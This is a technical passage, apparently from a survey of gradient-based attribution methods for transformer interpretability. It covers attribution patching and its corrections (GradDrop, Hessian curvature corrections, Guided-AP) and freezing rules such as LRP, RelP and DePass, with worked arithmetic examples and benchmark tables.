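2. Choose a layer and set the gradient through everything it adds to the residual stream to zero. The backward pass then leaves out every effect that travels through that layer.
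3. Score all components with this gradient and take the absolute value of each score.
4. Repeat for each of the model's L layers, add up each component's L absolute scores and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because a component scores 0 when its own layer is blocked. A component that has only a direct effect gets the same score in each of the other L − 1 passes, so its final score equals its ordinary score.

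In the example above, suppose the model has five layers, the component is in layer 1, and the whole indirect effect runs through layer 4. Blocking layer 4 leaves the direct effect of 1, and blocking any other layer gives 0. GradDrop's score is therefore 1/4, or 0.25. That is more than twice the true effect, but it is no longer 0, so the component can move up the list and be measured with a real patch. The correction is smaller in deeper models. With 36 layers and the indirect effect still running through only one of them, the score would be 1/35, or about 0.03.

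GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half that number if the program reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons on a prompt about which country a city is in. Kramár and colleagues highlight three of these neurons, two of which had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

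Averaging over many prompts reduces the need for GradDrop, because a component's effects may cancel on one prompt but not on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend both corrections (together called AtP*) only for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention components and the plain gradient for neurons.

They also offer a check for remaining false negatives. It patches random subsets of the lower-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that do not. If component effects are roughly additive, this gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking has missed.

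### Current uses

Nanda, Syed and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly on GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. Newer methods such as EAP-IG have overtaken EAP for building circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a large comparison of circuits, describes EAP-IG and RelP as its scoring methods.

The plain gradient is still used mainly as a first filter or estimate. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the same first-order formula to a model's weights instead of its activations. It patches attention heads exactly, but uses the gradient score to screen neurons, because patching every neuron would take too much compute. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a 2025 review still listed the adequacy of the first-order approximation as an open problem.

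*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) starts from plain attribution patching in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In an example from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Among the rest, errors on a given prompt tended to have the same sign. The method patches 256 neurons per layer. It first patches a sample of neurons with high and low scores, and adds the median error in that sample to the score of every neuron it has not patched. It uses the remaining patches on the neurons with the highest scores.

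In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the highest-scoring neurons. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent, with exact measurements for only 1 per cent of each layer's neurons.

When errors share a sign, averaging over more prompts also doesn't make the plain gradient accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads by measuring errors on some prompts and using them to correct average scores on others. For factual recall, the correction removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error in both models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 per cent, probably because they had measured errors on prompts where each head had a high score.

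## The case for correcting the gradient with curvature

Averaging over prompts does not remove attribution patching's errors, and in some models the errors overwhelm the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = 0.089) between attribution patching scores and real patching scores in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. Zhang and Wang argue for keeping the true gradient and adding a correction for each component. They estimate the correction from curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes.

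### The error as a Taylor series

Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, a + δ its activation on the other, and M the output as a function of that activation. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of M at a. Taylor's theorem gives the patching effect as

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, so its error is ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ). The quadratic form δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder Φ exists only because the curvature also changes along the way:

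Φ(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) · δᵀ[H(a + tδ) − H(a)]δ dt

Suppose the Hessian at a fraction t of the way along the path differs from its starting value by at most L₃ · t‖δ‖. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so |Φ(δ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6.

Zhang and Wang's correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the attribution patching score, leaving only Φ as error. For example, if M(a) = a³ and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true change in M is 27 − 1 = 26. The slope at 1 is 3, so the gradient estimate is 3 · 2 = 6. The second derivative at 1 is 6, so the correction is ½ · 6 · 2² = 12. This raises the estimate to 18 and reduces the error from 20 to 8.

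The correction works best for small patches. Halving δ divides the quadratic term by 4 and the bound on the remainder by 8. For large patches, the remainder can exceed the quadratic term, and the correction can then make the estimate worse.

### Computing curvature without the full Hessian

An activation with 4,096 entries has a Hessian with nearly 17 million entries. The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which a program can compute without building the matrix:

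1. Compute the gradient ∇M(a) with a forward and a backward pass, keeping a record of the operations in the backward pass.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, treating δ as a constant. The result is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to a. Entry i of the result is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, so the whole result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product with δ again and halve it.

In the cubic example, the gradient is 3a² and δ is 2, so step 2 gives 6a². Its derivative at a = 1 is 12, and step 4 gives ½ · 12 · 2 = 12, as before.

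In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts found that it took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, but four to five times as long in PyTorch for BERT and a vision transformer. Zhang and Wang measured 2.8 to 2.9 times the running time of attribution patching on GPT-2 and two Pythia models.

### Splitting a large patch into steps

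For patches too large for a single correction, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps. They compute the gradient and the curvature afresh at the start of each one. With aₖ = a + kδ/K, the estimate is

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + ½ (δ/K)ᵀH(aₖ)(δ/K)], for k = 0 to K − 1

Each step is K times shorter, so its remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K³). There are K steps, so the total is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²).

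With two steps, the cubic example goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 3. The estimate is 3 + ½ · 6 = 6 for the first step and 12 + ½ · 12 = 18 for the second. They sum to 24, so the error is 2, a quarter of the 8 left by a single correction. This matches the 1/K² rule exactly because the third derivative of a³ is constant.

The extra steps can matter a lot when attention is saturated. In the earlier two-token example, the weight drops by nearly 1, but the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.005. A single curvature correction raises the prediction only to 0.048, because the softmax's slope and curvature are both tiny at the starting point. Five steps give 0.95, because some of them start where the softmax is steep.

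Taking the gradient halfway along the path also removes the quadratic error, without second derivatives. For the cubic, the slope at 2 is 12, which gives 12 · 2 = 24, the same as the two-step estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching a model's whole state at the readout, where the model produces its answer. But moving each component to its midpoint separately takes one run per component, as exact patching does.

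### Accuracy and compute in larger models

The table gives Zhang and Wang's results for five of their 14 model-task pairs, again as the error on the top five attention heads relative to the full range of effects. The output was the log-probability of the correct next token. The contrasting prompt swapped the names for IOI and replaced one token with a random one for factual recall.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One correction | Five steps | Ten-step IG, one head at a time |
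|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed 82 per cent of the gradient's error on IOI but only 8 per cent on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for a second-order estimate. Using several steps brought the error back below the plain gradient's.

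The remaining errors are harder to explain. The multi-step correction and IG along one head's own path should both converge on the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, but both left an error of about 40 per cent on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. Too few steps can't be the whole explanation, because on IOI in Pythia-410M, IG's error was 17.26 per cent with 10 steps and 18.47 per cent with 35.

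At equal compute, the five-step correction and ten-step IG were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang's main argument for the correction is therefore that it needs less compute in large models. At 8 billion parameters or more, a single correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, against their estimate of 25 GPU-days for IG.

The IG estimate of 25 GPU-days assumes a separate path for every head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps for each require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Exact patching of the same heads takes only 1,024 forward passes. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes for IG because they moved many components together. Isolating each head is a stricter task than most IG-based circuit studies attempt.

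Better scores for single heads also changed which heads were included in a circuit. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, attribution patching ranked the repeated-name head 27th. One correction raised it to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th, and the top 20 then contained all 20 heads with the largest true effects. On a task about choosing a later year, five steps raised the overlap with GPT-2's true top five heads from 70.1 to 83.2 per cent.

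### A warning score for each component

The same quadratic term can warn that a score is untrustworthy. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, for which a high value means low reliability:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |∇M(a) · δ|)

R is the size of the missing quadratic term relative to the gradient's estimate. In the cubic example, R is 12/6 = 2, while the actual error is 20/6, or about 3.3 times the estimate. For the saturated softmax, R is about 8, which is large enough to show that the gradient's estimate is unreliable, even though a single curvature correction there is far too small. R can't reveal an error where the function is flat, because the gradient and the curvature are both zero.

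Zhang and Wang tested how well the score, R, detects relative errors above 50 per cent, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of R > 0.3 caught 89 per cent of these errors. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and 36 per cent of the flagged ones had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all components had such errors, so a flagged component was roughly twice as likely to have one as a component picked at random. The score did much better once they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. Among the rest, a randomly chosen estimate with an error above 50 per cent had a higher R than a randomly chosen estimate with a smaller error more than 97 per cent of the time.

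They propose using R to decide which components to correct. On IOI in GPT-2, they report that correcting only components with R above 0.1 captured 97 per cent of the gain with 28 per cent of the compute. But computing R exactly already requires δᵀHδ, and the correction is half of that quantity, so a single correction then takes essentially no extra compute. R can save compute only when the next stage is more computationally demanding, such as a multi-step correction or a real patch.

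### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang's explanation for the errors is that they come mainly from the network's response downstream of the patched component. For a neuron with input z and output h = f(z), the chain rule separates the two sources of curvature:

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) · f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) · f′(z)²

The f″ term comes from the neuron's own activation function, and the d²M/dh² term comes from everything after it. Across three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Corrections based on f″(z) alone produced errors above 750 per cent.

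If this explanation is right, correcting operations one at a time cannot remove most of the error, because the curvature builds up across many of them. Some of Zhang and Wang's results fit this. On neuron inputs in Pythia-410M, the two corrections in Kramár and colleagues' AtP* reduced the median error only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent, while the Hessian correction reduced it to 11.7 per cent. But Zhang and Wang had to reimplement AtP*, and they describe its GradDrop step differently from the original. They also found that GIM, which changes the gradient through the softmax, usually estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than the plain gradient did.

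The evidence about neurons is weaker than the curvature ratio suggests. The chain rule multiplies f″(z) by dM/dh, the effect of the neuron's output on the model's output. The local estimate that Zhang and Wang tested leaves out dM/dh, so it would be wrong even if all the curvature came from the activation function.

Their own measurements also suggest that the activation function is a source of the gradient's error. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output to the matching value, and the downstream network is the same in both cases. Yet the gradient's median error in Pythia-2.8B was 35.4 per cent for neuron inputs and only 6.2 per cent for neuron outputs. The difference comes from treating the activation function as a straight line, so for single neurons most of the error appears to arise at the neuron itself. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patched the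 output, after the head's own softmax, so any curvature had to come from later in the network.

None of this tests RelP, which Zhang and Wang left out of their main comparison because they said it works at a different granularity. Each of RelP's freezing rules is local, but together they change the gradient through the whole downstream network. A failure to correct one neuron's activation function is therefore weak evidence about how well freezing works.

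### Isolated effects and joint effects

Zhang and Wang save compute by using a single Hessian-vector product to calculate every component's share of the correction. Component i's share is ½ Σⱼ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with every other component, so it differs from the correction for patching component i alone, which is only ½ δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ.

Suppose M = x · y, and both components go from 1 to 2. Patching x alone changes the output from 1 to 2, and the gradient predicts this change of 1 exactly. The curvature correction from the shared product adds ½ to each component's score, making it 1.5. The scores sum to 3, the true effect of patching both together, but each overstates the effect of patching one component alone. Zhang and Wang make the same objection to versions of IG that move all components at once.

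In a real model, interactions can far outweigh a component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues measured this on IOI in Qwen3-8B. For the median head, the combined size of the interaction terms was 5.8 times the head's own curvature when they considered 32 heads, and 77 times when they considered all 1,152.

Isolating each component requires a separate Hessian-vector product, which removes the compute advantage. In the same model, one product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches of 16. The table shows their comparison on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B for IOI. Error is summed across all 14,336 neurons in a layer, then divided by the total size of their true effects. The curvature and IG methods corrected only the 256 highest-scoring neurons.

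| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| One curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Eight-point IG, one neuron at a time | 1.31% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly.

### Learning the error from real patches

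Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, corrects scores by the median error of a patched sample. It requires only that the unmeasured errors resemble the measured ones, so it needs no theory of where the error comes from. To get a representative sample, it sorts the neurons by score, divides them into eight equal groups and draws the same number from each. In the main experiments, this sample used 64 of the 256 patches per layer.

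The median works better than the mean here because a few errors are very large. Suppose five neurons have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, a total of 5.8. Shifting every score by the median, 0.2, reduces the total error to 5.0, while shifting by the mean, 1.16, raises it to about 7.7. Running real patches on the highest-scoring neurons then corrects many of the largest errors.

The choice of sample matters just as much. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the 256 highest-scoring neurons instead, the shift made the remaining scores worse in eight of nine model-task settings. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled the error compared with no shift.

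How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the task. On IOI, it was 7.9 times faster at reaching an average error of 1 per cent than patching neurons from the top of the ranking. On subject-verb agreement, patching just 32 neurons reached the same target faster than Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2 per cent.

To correct averages over many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate error for each component from an initial set of prompts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the component's true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues project that learning the corrections would become worth the compute after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts in the settings where the corrections helped. For studies of 100 prompts, using the same compute for additional exact patches gave lower error in every setting.

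## The case for freezing the nonlinear parts

Curvature corrections and measured errors both start from the true gradient and use extra computation to improve it. Freezing needs no extra computation because it changes the gradient itself, by treating input-dependent factors such as attention weights as constants in the backward pass. For a single number x and a factor s(x), the product rule gives

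d/dx [s(x) · x] = s(x) + x · s′(x)

Freezing keeps the first term, which describes how the signal passes through the step at the factor's current value, and drops the second, which describes how the factor itself would change. This gives the gradient of a replacement model in which attention and normalisation are linear and each gated MLP multiplies two linear functions.

Dropping part of a derivative makes it less accurate for small changes. It can still be worth doing because the plain gradient is a poor tool for dividing an output among its inputs, most obviously at normalisation layers.

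### Why gradient times input vanishes at normalisation

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) checked whether gradient times input conserves the total attribution at each layer, meaning that the scores of the values entering the layer have the same sum as the scores of the values leaving it. At LayerNorm, almost the whole total disappears. They call this relevance collapse, using the relevance-propagation literature's term for an attribution score, "relevance".

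RMSNorm has the same problem because it is scale-invariant. Let n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖. Multiplying h by a positive number c also multiplies its length by c, so n(ch) = n(h). Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives, for every entry j of the normalised vector,

Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂nⱼ/∂hᵢ = 0

If the output F depends on h only through n(h), the chain rule then gives

Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂F/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂nⱼ · (Σᵢ hᵢ · ∂nⱼ/∂hᵢ) = 0

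The scores therefore sum to zero whatever the output is. In practice, RMSNorm adds a small constant ε to the mean square m of the entries to avoid dividing by zero, so the total is multiplied by ε/(ε + m) instead of becoming zero. Ali and colleagues derive the same factor for LayerNorm, with the variance in place of m. If ε is 0.00001 and m is 1, about one part in 100,000 of the total remains.

For example, let h = (3, 4), and let F be the first entry of the normalised vector, √2 · 3/5 = 0.849. Gradient times input gives the first entry of h a score of 0.543 and the second a score of −0.543. The scores sum to zero because scaling h leaves F unchanged. The derivatives are correct, but the scores do not divide 0.849 between the two entries.

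In a whole transformer, the scores of the embeddings usually don't sum to zero, because the residual stream bypasses the normalisation in front of each block, but their sum need not match the logit either. Ali and colleagues compared the sum with the logit in a film-review classifier and a handwritten-digit classifier. On the digits, the two were almost anticorrelated.

### The freezing rules

Programs implement freezing with a stop-gradient operation, written sg below and called `detach()` in PyTorch. It returns its argument unchanged in the forward pass and has zero derivative in the backward pass. The table gives the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list for transformers. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and GELU is the activation function in GPT-2 and other older models.

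| Part | Forward pass | With stop-gradients |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | √d · h / ‖h‖ | √d · h / sg(‖h‖) |
| LayerNorm | (h − mean(h)) / std(h) | (h − mean(h)) / sg(std(h)) |
| Attention | Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ | Σⱼ sg(Aᵢⱼ) vⱼ |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | z · sg(σ(z)) |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | z · sg(Φ(z)) |
| Product of two activations | a · b | ½ab + sg(½ab) |

With the length frozen, RMSNorm multiplies every entry by the same constant. For h = (3, 4), that constant is √2/5, or about 0.283. If the output is the first normalised entry, the first entry of h scores 3 · 0.283 = 0.849 and the second scores 0, so the scores sum to the output.

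In an attention head, the plain gradient passes credit to the values and also, through the attention weights, to the queries and keys. Ali and colleagues show that this adds an extra amount to the total. For a head with raw scores s and values v, gradient times input sums to the head's output plus 2 · Cov(s, v), where the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The queries and keys contribute one covariance each. Suppose a head attends to two positions with raw scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881, but gradient times input sums to 1.301. The plain gradient therefore gives too much credit to heads that attend most to the positions with the largest values. Freezing the attention weights removes the excess by sending all the credit to the values and none to the queries and keys.

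**Activation functions.** At z = 2, SiLU outputs 2 · σ(2) = 1.762. Its derivative there is 1.091, so gradient times input gives 2.182. Using the frozen slope, σ(2) = 0.881, gives 1.762, which matches the output. For negative inputs, gradient times input can have the wrong sign. At z = −2 the output is −0.238, but gradient times input gives +0.182 because SiLU slopes downwards there. The frozen slope again matches the output. For ReLU, which multiplies its input by 1 or 0, the frozen slope is the same as the true derivative.

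In the product 3 · 4 = 12, the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor. Gradient times input therefore credits each factor with the whole product, 12, for a total of 24. The half rule halves both gradients, so each factor gets 6.

A neuron in a gated MLP needs both of the last two rules. If its gate input is 2 and its other input is 3, its output is 1.762 · 3 = 5.285. Plain gradient times input gives the two inputs a total attribution of 11.83. Freezing σ reduces this to 10.57, exactly twice the output, and the half rule reduces it to 5.285, which matches the output. Arora and colleagues point out that without the half rule, attribution doubles each time a path passes through a gated MLP. After ten gated MLPs, a path's attribution would be 1,024 times too large.

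Splitting 3 · 4 equally between its factors gives the right total, and so does freezing one factor and giving all 12 to the other. The attention rule uses the second method for the product of weight and value.

Ali and colleagues tested the attention and normalisation rules separately. For text, they started with a sentence of only placeholder tokens and restored the real words in order of their scores. They used the area under a curve to measure how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On film reviews, the plain gradient scored 0.847, freezing attention 0.855, freezing LayerNorm 0.907 and freezing both 0.908. Freezing both was best on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from freezing LayerNorm. On three datasets, freezing attention alone did no better than the plain gradient.

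### From relevance propagation to a modified gradient

The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015. For a linear layer zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ, LRP divides each output's score Rⱼ among the inputs in proportion to what they add to the sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Suppose the score of each output is the output times some gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ. Then zⱼ cancels in this rule, leaving Rᵢ = zᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. The sum is exactly what the chain rule passes back to zᵢ, so the input's LRP score is also an activation times a gradient.

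*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves similar equivalences for the other rules. For an activation function, LRP passes the score through unchanged, which is the same as using the frozen slope SiLU(z)/z = σ(z). For a product, giving all the credit to one factor is the same as placing a stop-gradient on the other. Researchers first used the product rule to extend LRP to recurrent networks, and Ali and colleagues later applied it to attention. Their implementation left the MLP's activation functions unchanged. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementation for a complete transformer appeared in 2023.

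The equivalence makes LRP easier to compute. The original rule divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero, so programs add a stabilising constant that slightly distorts the scores. The gradient version needs no division. Arras and colleagues found that the gradient version of AttnLRP, a variant that applies the half rule to attention, was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that calculates every share explicitly, on BERT-base and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Freezing can also be faster than computing the plain gradient, because the backward pass skips branches of the computation. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per film review with both of their rules and 0.017 seconds without them.

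### Completeness from a zero baseline

Arora and colleagues prove that the rules together give completeness. Their proof uses homogeneous functions. A function f is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying its whole input by α multiplies its output by αᵏ:

f(αx) = αᵏ f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

For a homogeneous function, the total of gradient times input equals the degree times the output. RMSNorm has degree 0 (ignoring ε), so its total is zero, which is called relevance collapse. A linear function has degree 1, so its total equals the output. A product of two linear functions has degree 2, so its total is twice the output.

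The proof then has three steps:

1. Freezing makes RMSNorm and attention linear. They now have degree 1, so gradient times input conserves the total.
2. Freezing σ turns the MLP's neurons into s ⊙ Gx ⊙ Ux, where s holds the constant values of σ. This has degree 2, so gradient times input gives twice the output, and the half rule corrects it.
3. Let x be the residual vectors entering a block, y the vectors leaving it, and J the matrix of modified derivatives, including the residual connection. The first two steps show that Jx = y. If g is the gradient at y, the gradient at x is Jᵀg. The total at x is therefore x · Jᵀg = Jx · g = y · g, the same as the total at y.

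Repeating the third step from the logit down to the embeddings gives scores that sum to the logit. The scores for the residual stream after any block also sum to the logit across all positions.

The proof assumes that no layer has a bias term, a constant added to its output. If y = Wx + b, gradient times input recovers only Wx. For y = 2x + 3 at x = 1, the output is 5 but x scores only 2, because the other 3 comes from the bias. The equations of Arora and colleagues have no biases, which fits Llama. GPT-2 has biases throughout, so its token scores generally don't sum to the logit unless the biases get scores of their own. Arras and colleagues suggest checking an implementation by setting every bias to zero, because the scores should then sum exactly to the output. Ali and colleagues found in their tests that the frozen scores followed the output closely, and they attributed the small remaining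 gaps to biases.

Biases also explain why freezing gives x no credit for the output of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the function is flat. The ReLU is off there, so the whole output of 1 comes from the constant term.

### When one pass gives integrated gradients exactly

If F is linear, its gradient is the same at every point on the path from zero to x. The average gradient in IG is then just the gradient at x:

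xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (αx) dα = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, extend this to homogeneous functions of any degree k ≥ 1. The gradient of such a function has degree k − 1, so at αx it is αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. The integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is 1/k, and therefore

IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

For a product of two inputs, k = 2 and the formula reduces to the half rule. For 3 · 4, both methods give each factor a score of 6.

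Hesse and colleagues used the formula to design networks whose IG can be computed exactly in a single pass. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, though it isn't linear. Scaling the input by a positive number scales every value inside the network by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path from zero. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table shows how often the right label was among the top five guesses, and the average relative difference between gradient times input and numerically computed IG.

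| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference from IG with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points and removed almost all of the difference from IG. Hesse and colleagues wanted a fast method because they use attributions during training to discourage a network from relying on the wrong features. They estimate that a comparable sampling method with 32 reference samples would make training a ResNet-50 about 130 times slower. They also warn that a zero baseline tends to give low scores to features with values close to zero, whether or not those features matter.

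Transformers don't meet Hesse and colleagues' homogeneity condition, because RMSNorm has degree 0 and softmax and SiLU are not homogeneous. Their method changes the network so that its true gradient gives attributions with the right total, while freezing changes the gradient and leaves the network unchanged.

The frozen gradient and IG attributions have the same total, but they can divide it differently, even within the replacement model, once one gated MLP feeds into another. For example, in 2 · (3 · 4) = 24, the half rule assigns 12 to the 2 and 12 to the inner product, which is then split into 6 for the 3 and 6 for the 4. IG assigns 8 to each number because the whole expression has degree 3. The half rule therefore gives more credit to inputs that enter the computation later.

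On the real RMSNorm, the gap can be much larger. For h = (3, 4) and ε = 0.00001, IG from a zero baseline gives scores of 4.49 and −3.65, while freezing gives 0.849 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.849. The IG scores are large because RMSNorm's derivatives grow as the vector gets shorter, and the size of the scores grows without limit as ε shrinks. This favours freezing when the baseline is zero, since a constant that exists only to prevent division by zero shouldn't determine how much credit an entry gets.

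### Running the frozen model forwards

The same approximation works in the other direction. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split each position's residual vector into parts and carry all the parts forward through the model. The parts can be the contributions of different input tokens, heads or neurons. To split by token, the method works as follows:

1. At the embeddings, each position's vector belongs entirely to its own token.
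2. At RMSNorm, the method multiplies every part by the scale from the ordinary forward pass.
3. At attention, it moves the parts between positions with the ordinary attention weights.
4. At the MLP, it keeps each neuron's activation fixed and divides the neuron's output among the parts.
5. At the end, it reads off how much each part adds to the logit.

DePass splits each residual vector into parts that sum to the real vector at every layer. A backward pass scores every component for one chosen output, while a DePass run follows one chosen set of parts to every later position and layer. A researcher can therefore trace any direction in the residual stream back to the tokens that produced it. This needs a lot of memory, because splitting a 1,000-token prompt by token means carrying 1,000 vectors at each position.

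DePass differs from the backward rules at the MLP. It measures how much each part contributes to a neuron's input, then uses a softmax to turn these contributions into shares of the neuron's output. A softmax never gives zero, so even a part that contributes nothing to the input gets some of the output. If one part contributes 2 and 99 others contribute 0, the first gets only 7 per cent of the output. Freezing σ would give it all of the output, though the shares add up to the correct total under both methods.

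Hong and colleagues tested DePass on prompts that contained false information. They trained a linear probe to detect untruthful activations, used DePass to find the tokens responsible for the probe's output, and masked those tokens. On one factual dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered 57.5 per cent of questions correctly without the false information and 10.2 per cent with it. Masking raised accuracy from 10.2 to 43.1 per cent, compared with 25.7 per cent for an earlier method that applied a probe to each token's own activations. On a second dataset, the earlier method did better for both Qwen2 models. Like the backward rules, DePass treats the attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one position and not another.

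### Small changes, large changes and other inputs

The replacement model preserves the output at one input and, without biases, the total of the scores, but not the model's true sensitivities. For example, raising SiLU's input from 2 to 2.1 raises its output by 0.109. The true slope at 2 predicts this correctly, while the frozen slope predicts 0.088. Resetting the input from 2 to zero lowers the output by 1.762, which the frozen slope predicts exactly and the true slope overestimates at 2.182. Arras and colleagues describe the general trade-off in similar terms, saying that plain gradients avoid the simplifications of freezing but explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself.

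However, freezing is not always better for large changes. The table uses h = (3, 4) again and compares each score with the entry's effect, which is the output minus the output with that entry reset to zero.

| Entry of h | Plain gradient | Freezing | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| 4 | −0.543 | 0 | −0.566 |

Freezing the normalisation scale gives exactly the right attribution for the first entry but misses the second entry's effect completely, while the plain gradient is nearly right for the second. The second entry affects the output only by making the vector longer, which shrinks the first entry after normalisation, and freezing ignores any effect that works by changing the scale. This omission matters less for components that are small relative to the residual stream.

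Each prompt also needs its own replacement model, because the model keeps the attention weights, scales and values of σ computed for that prompt. If the model built for "The Eiffel Tower is in" received the embeddings of "The Colosseum is in", it would still use the values from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and its output would generally differ from the real model's.

The completeness proof holds only for a baseline of zero. With a contrasting prompt as the baseline, RelP multiplies the frozen gradient by the difference between the two activations, and the scores need not sum to the difference between the two outputs. Many circuit studies use contrasting prompts, so in those studies the case for freezing depends on how well it performs in experiments.

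## How frozen gradients perform in circuit tracing

Two research groups developed RelP at about the same time. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well its scores predict the effects of activation patching. Arora and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour remains when only the highest-scoring neurons keep working normally.

### Predicting the effects of patching

RelP is attribution patching with the gradient of the replacement model. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the contrasting one, and M* is the replacement model's output, the score is

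(a′ − a) · ∇M*(a)

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in which the second prompt swaps the roles of the two people. They scored the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the real patching effects. Each cell of the table gives the number for the plain gradient, followed by the number for RelP.

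| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
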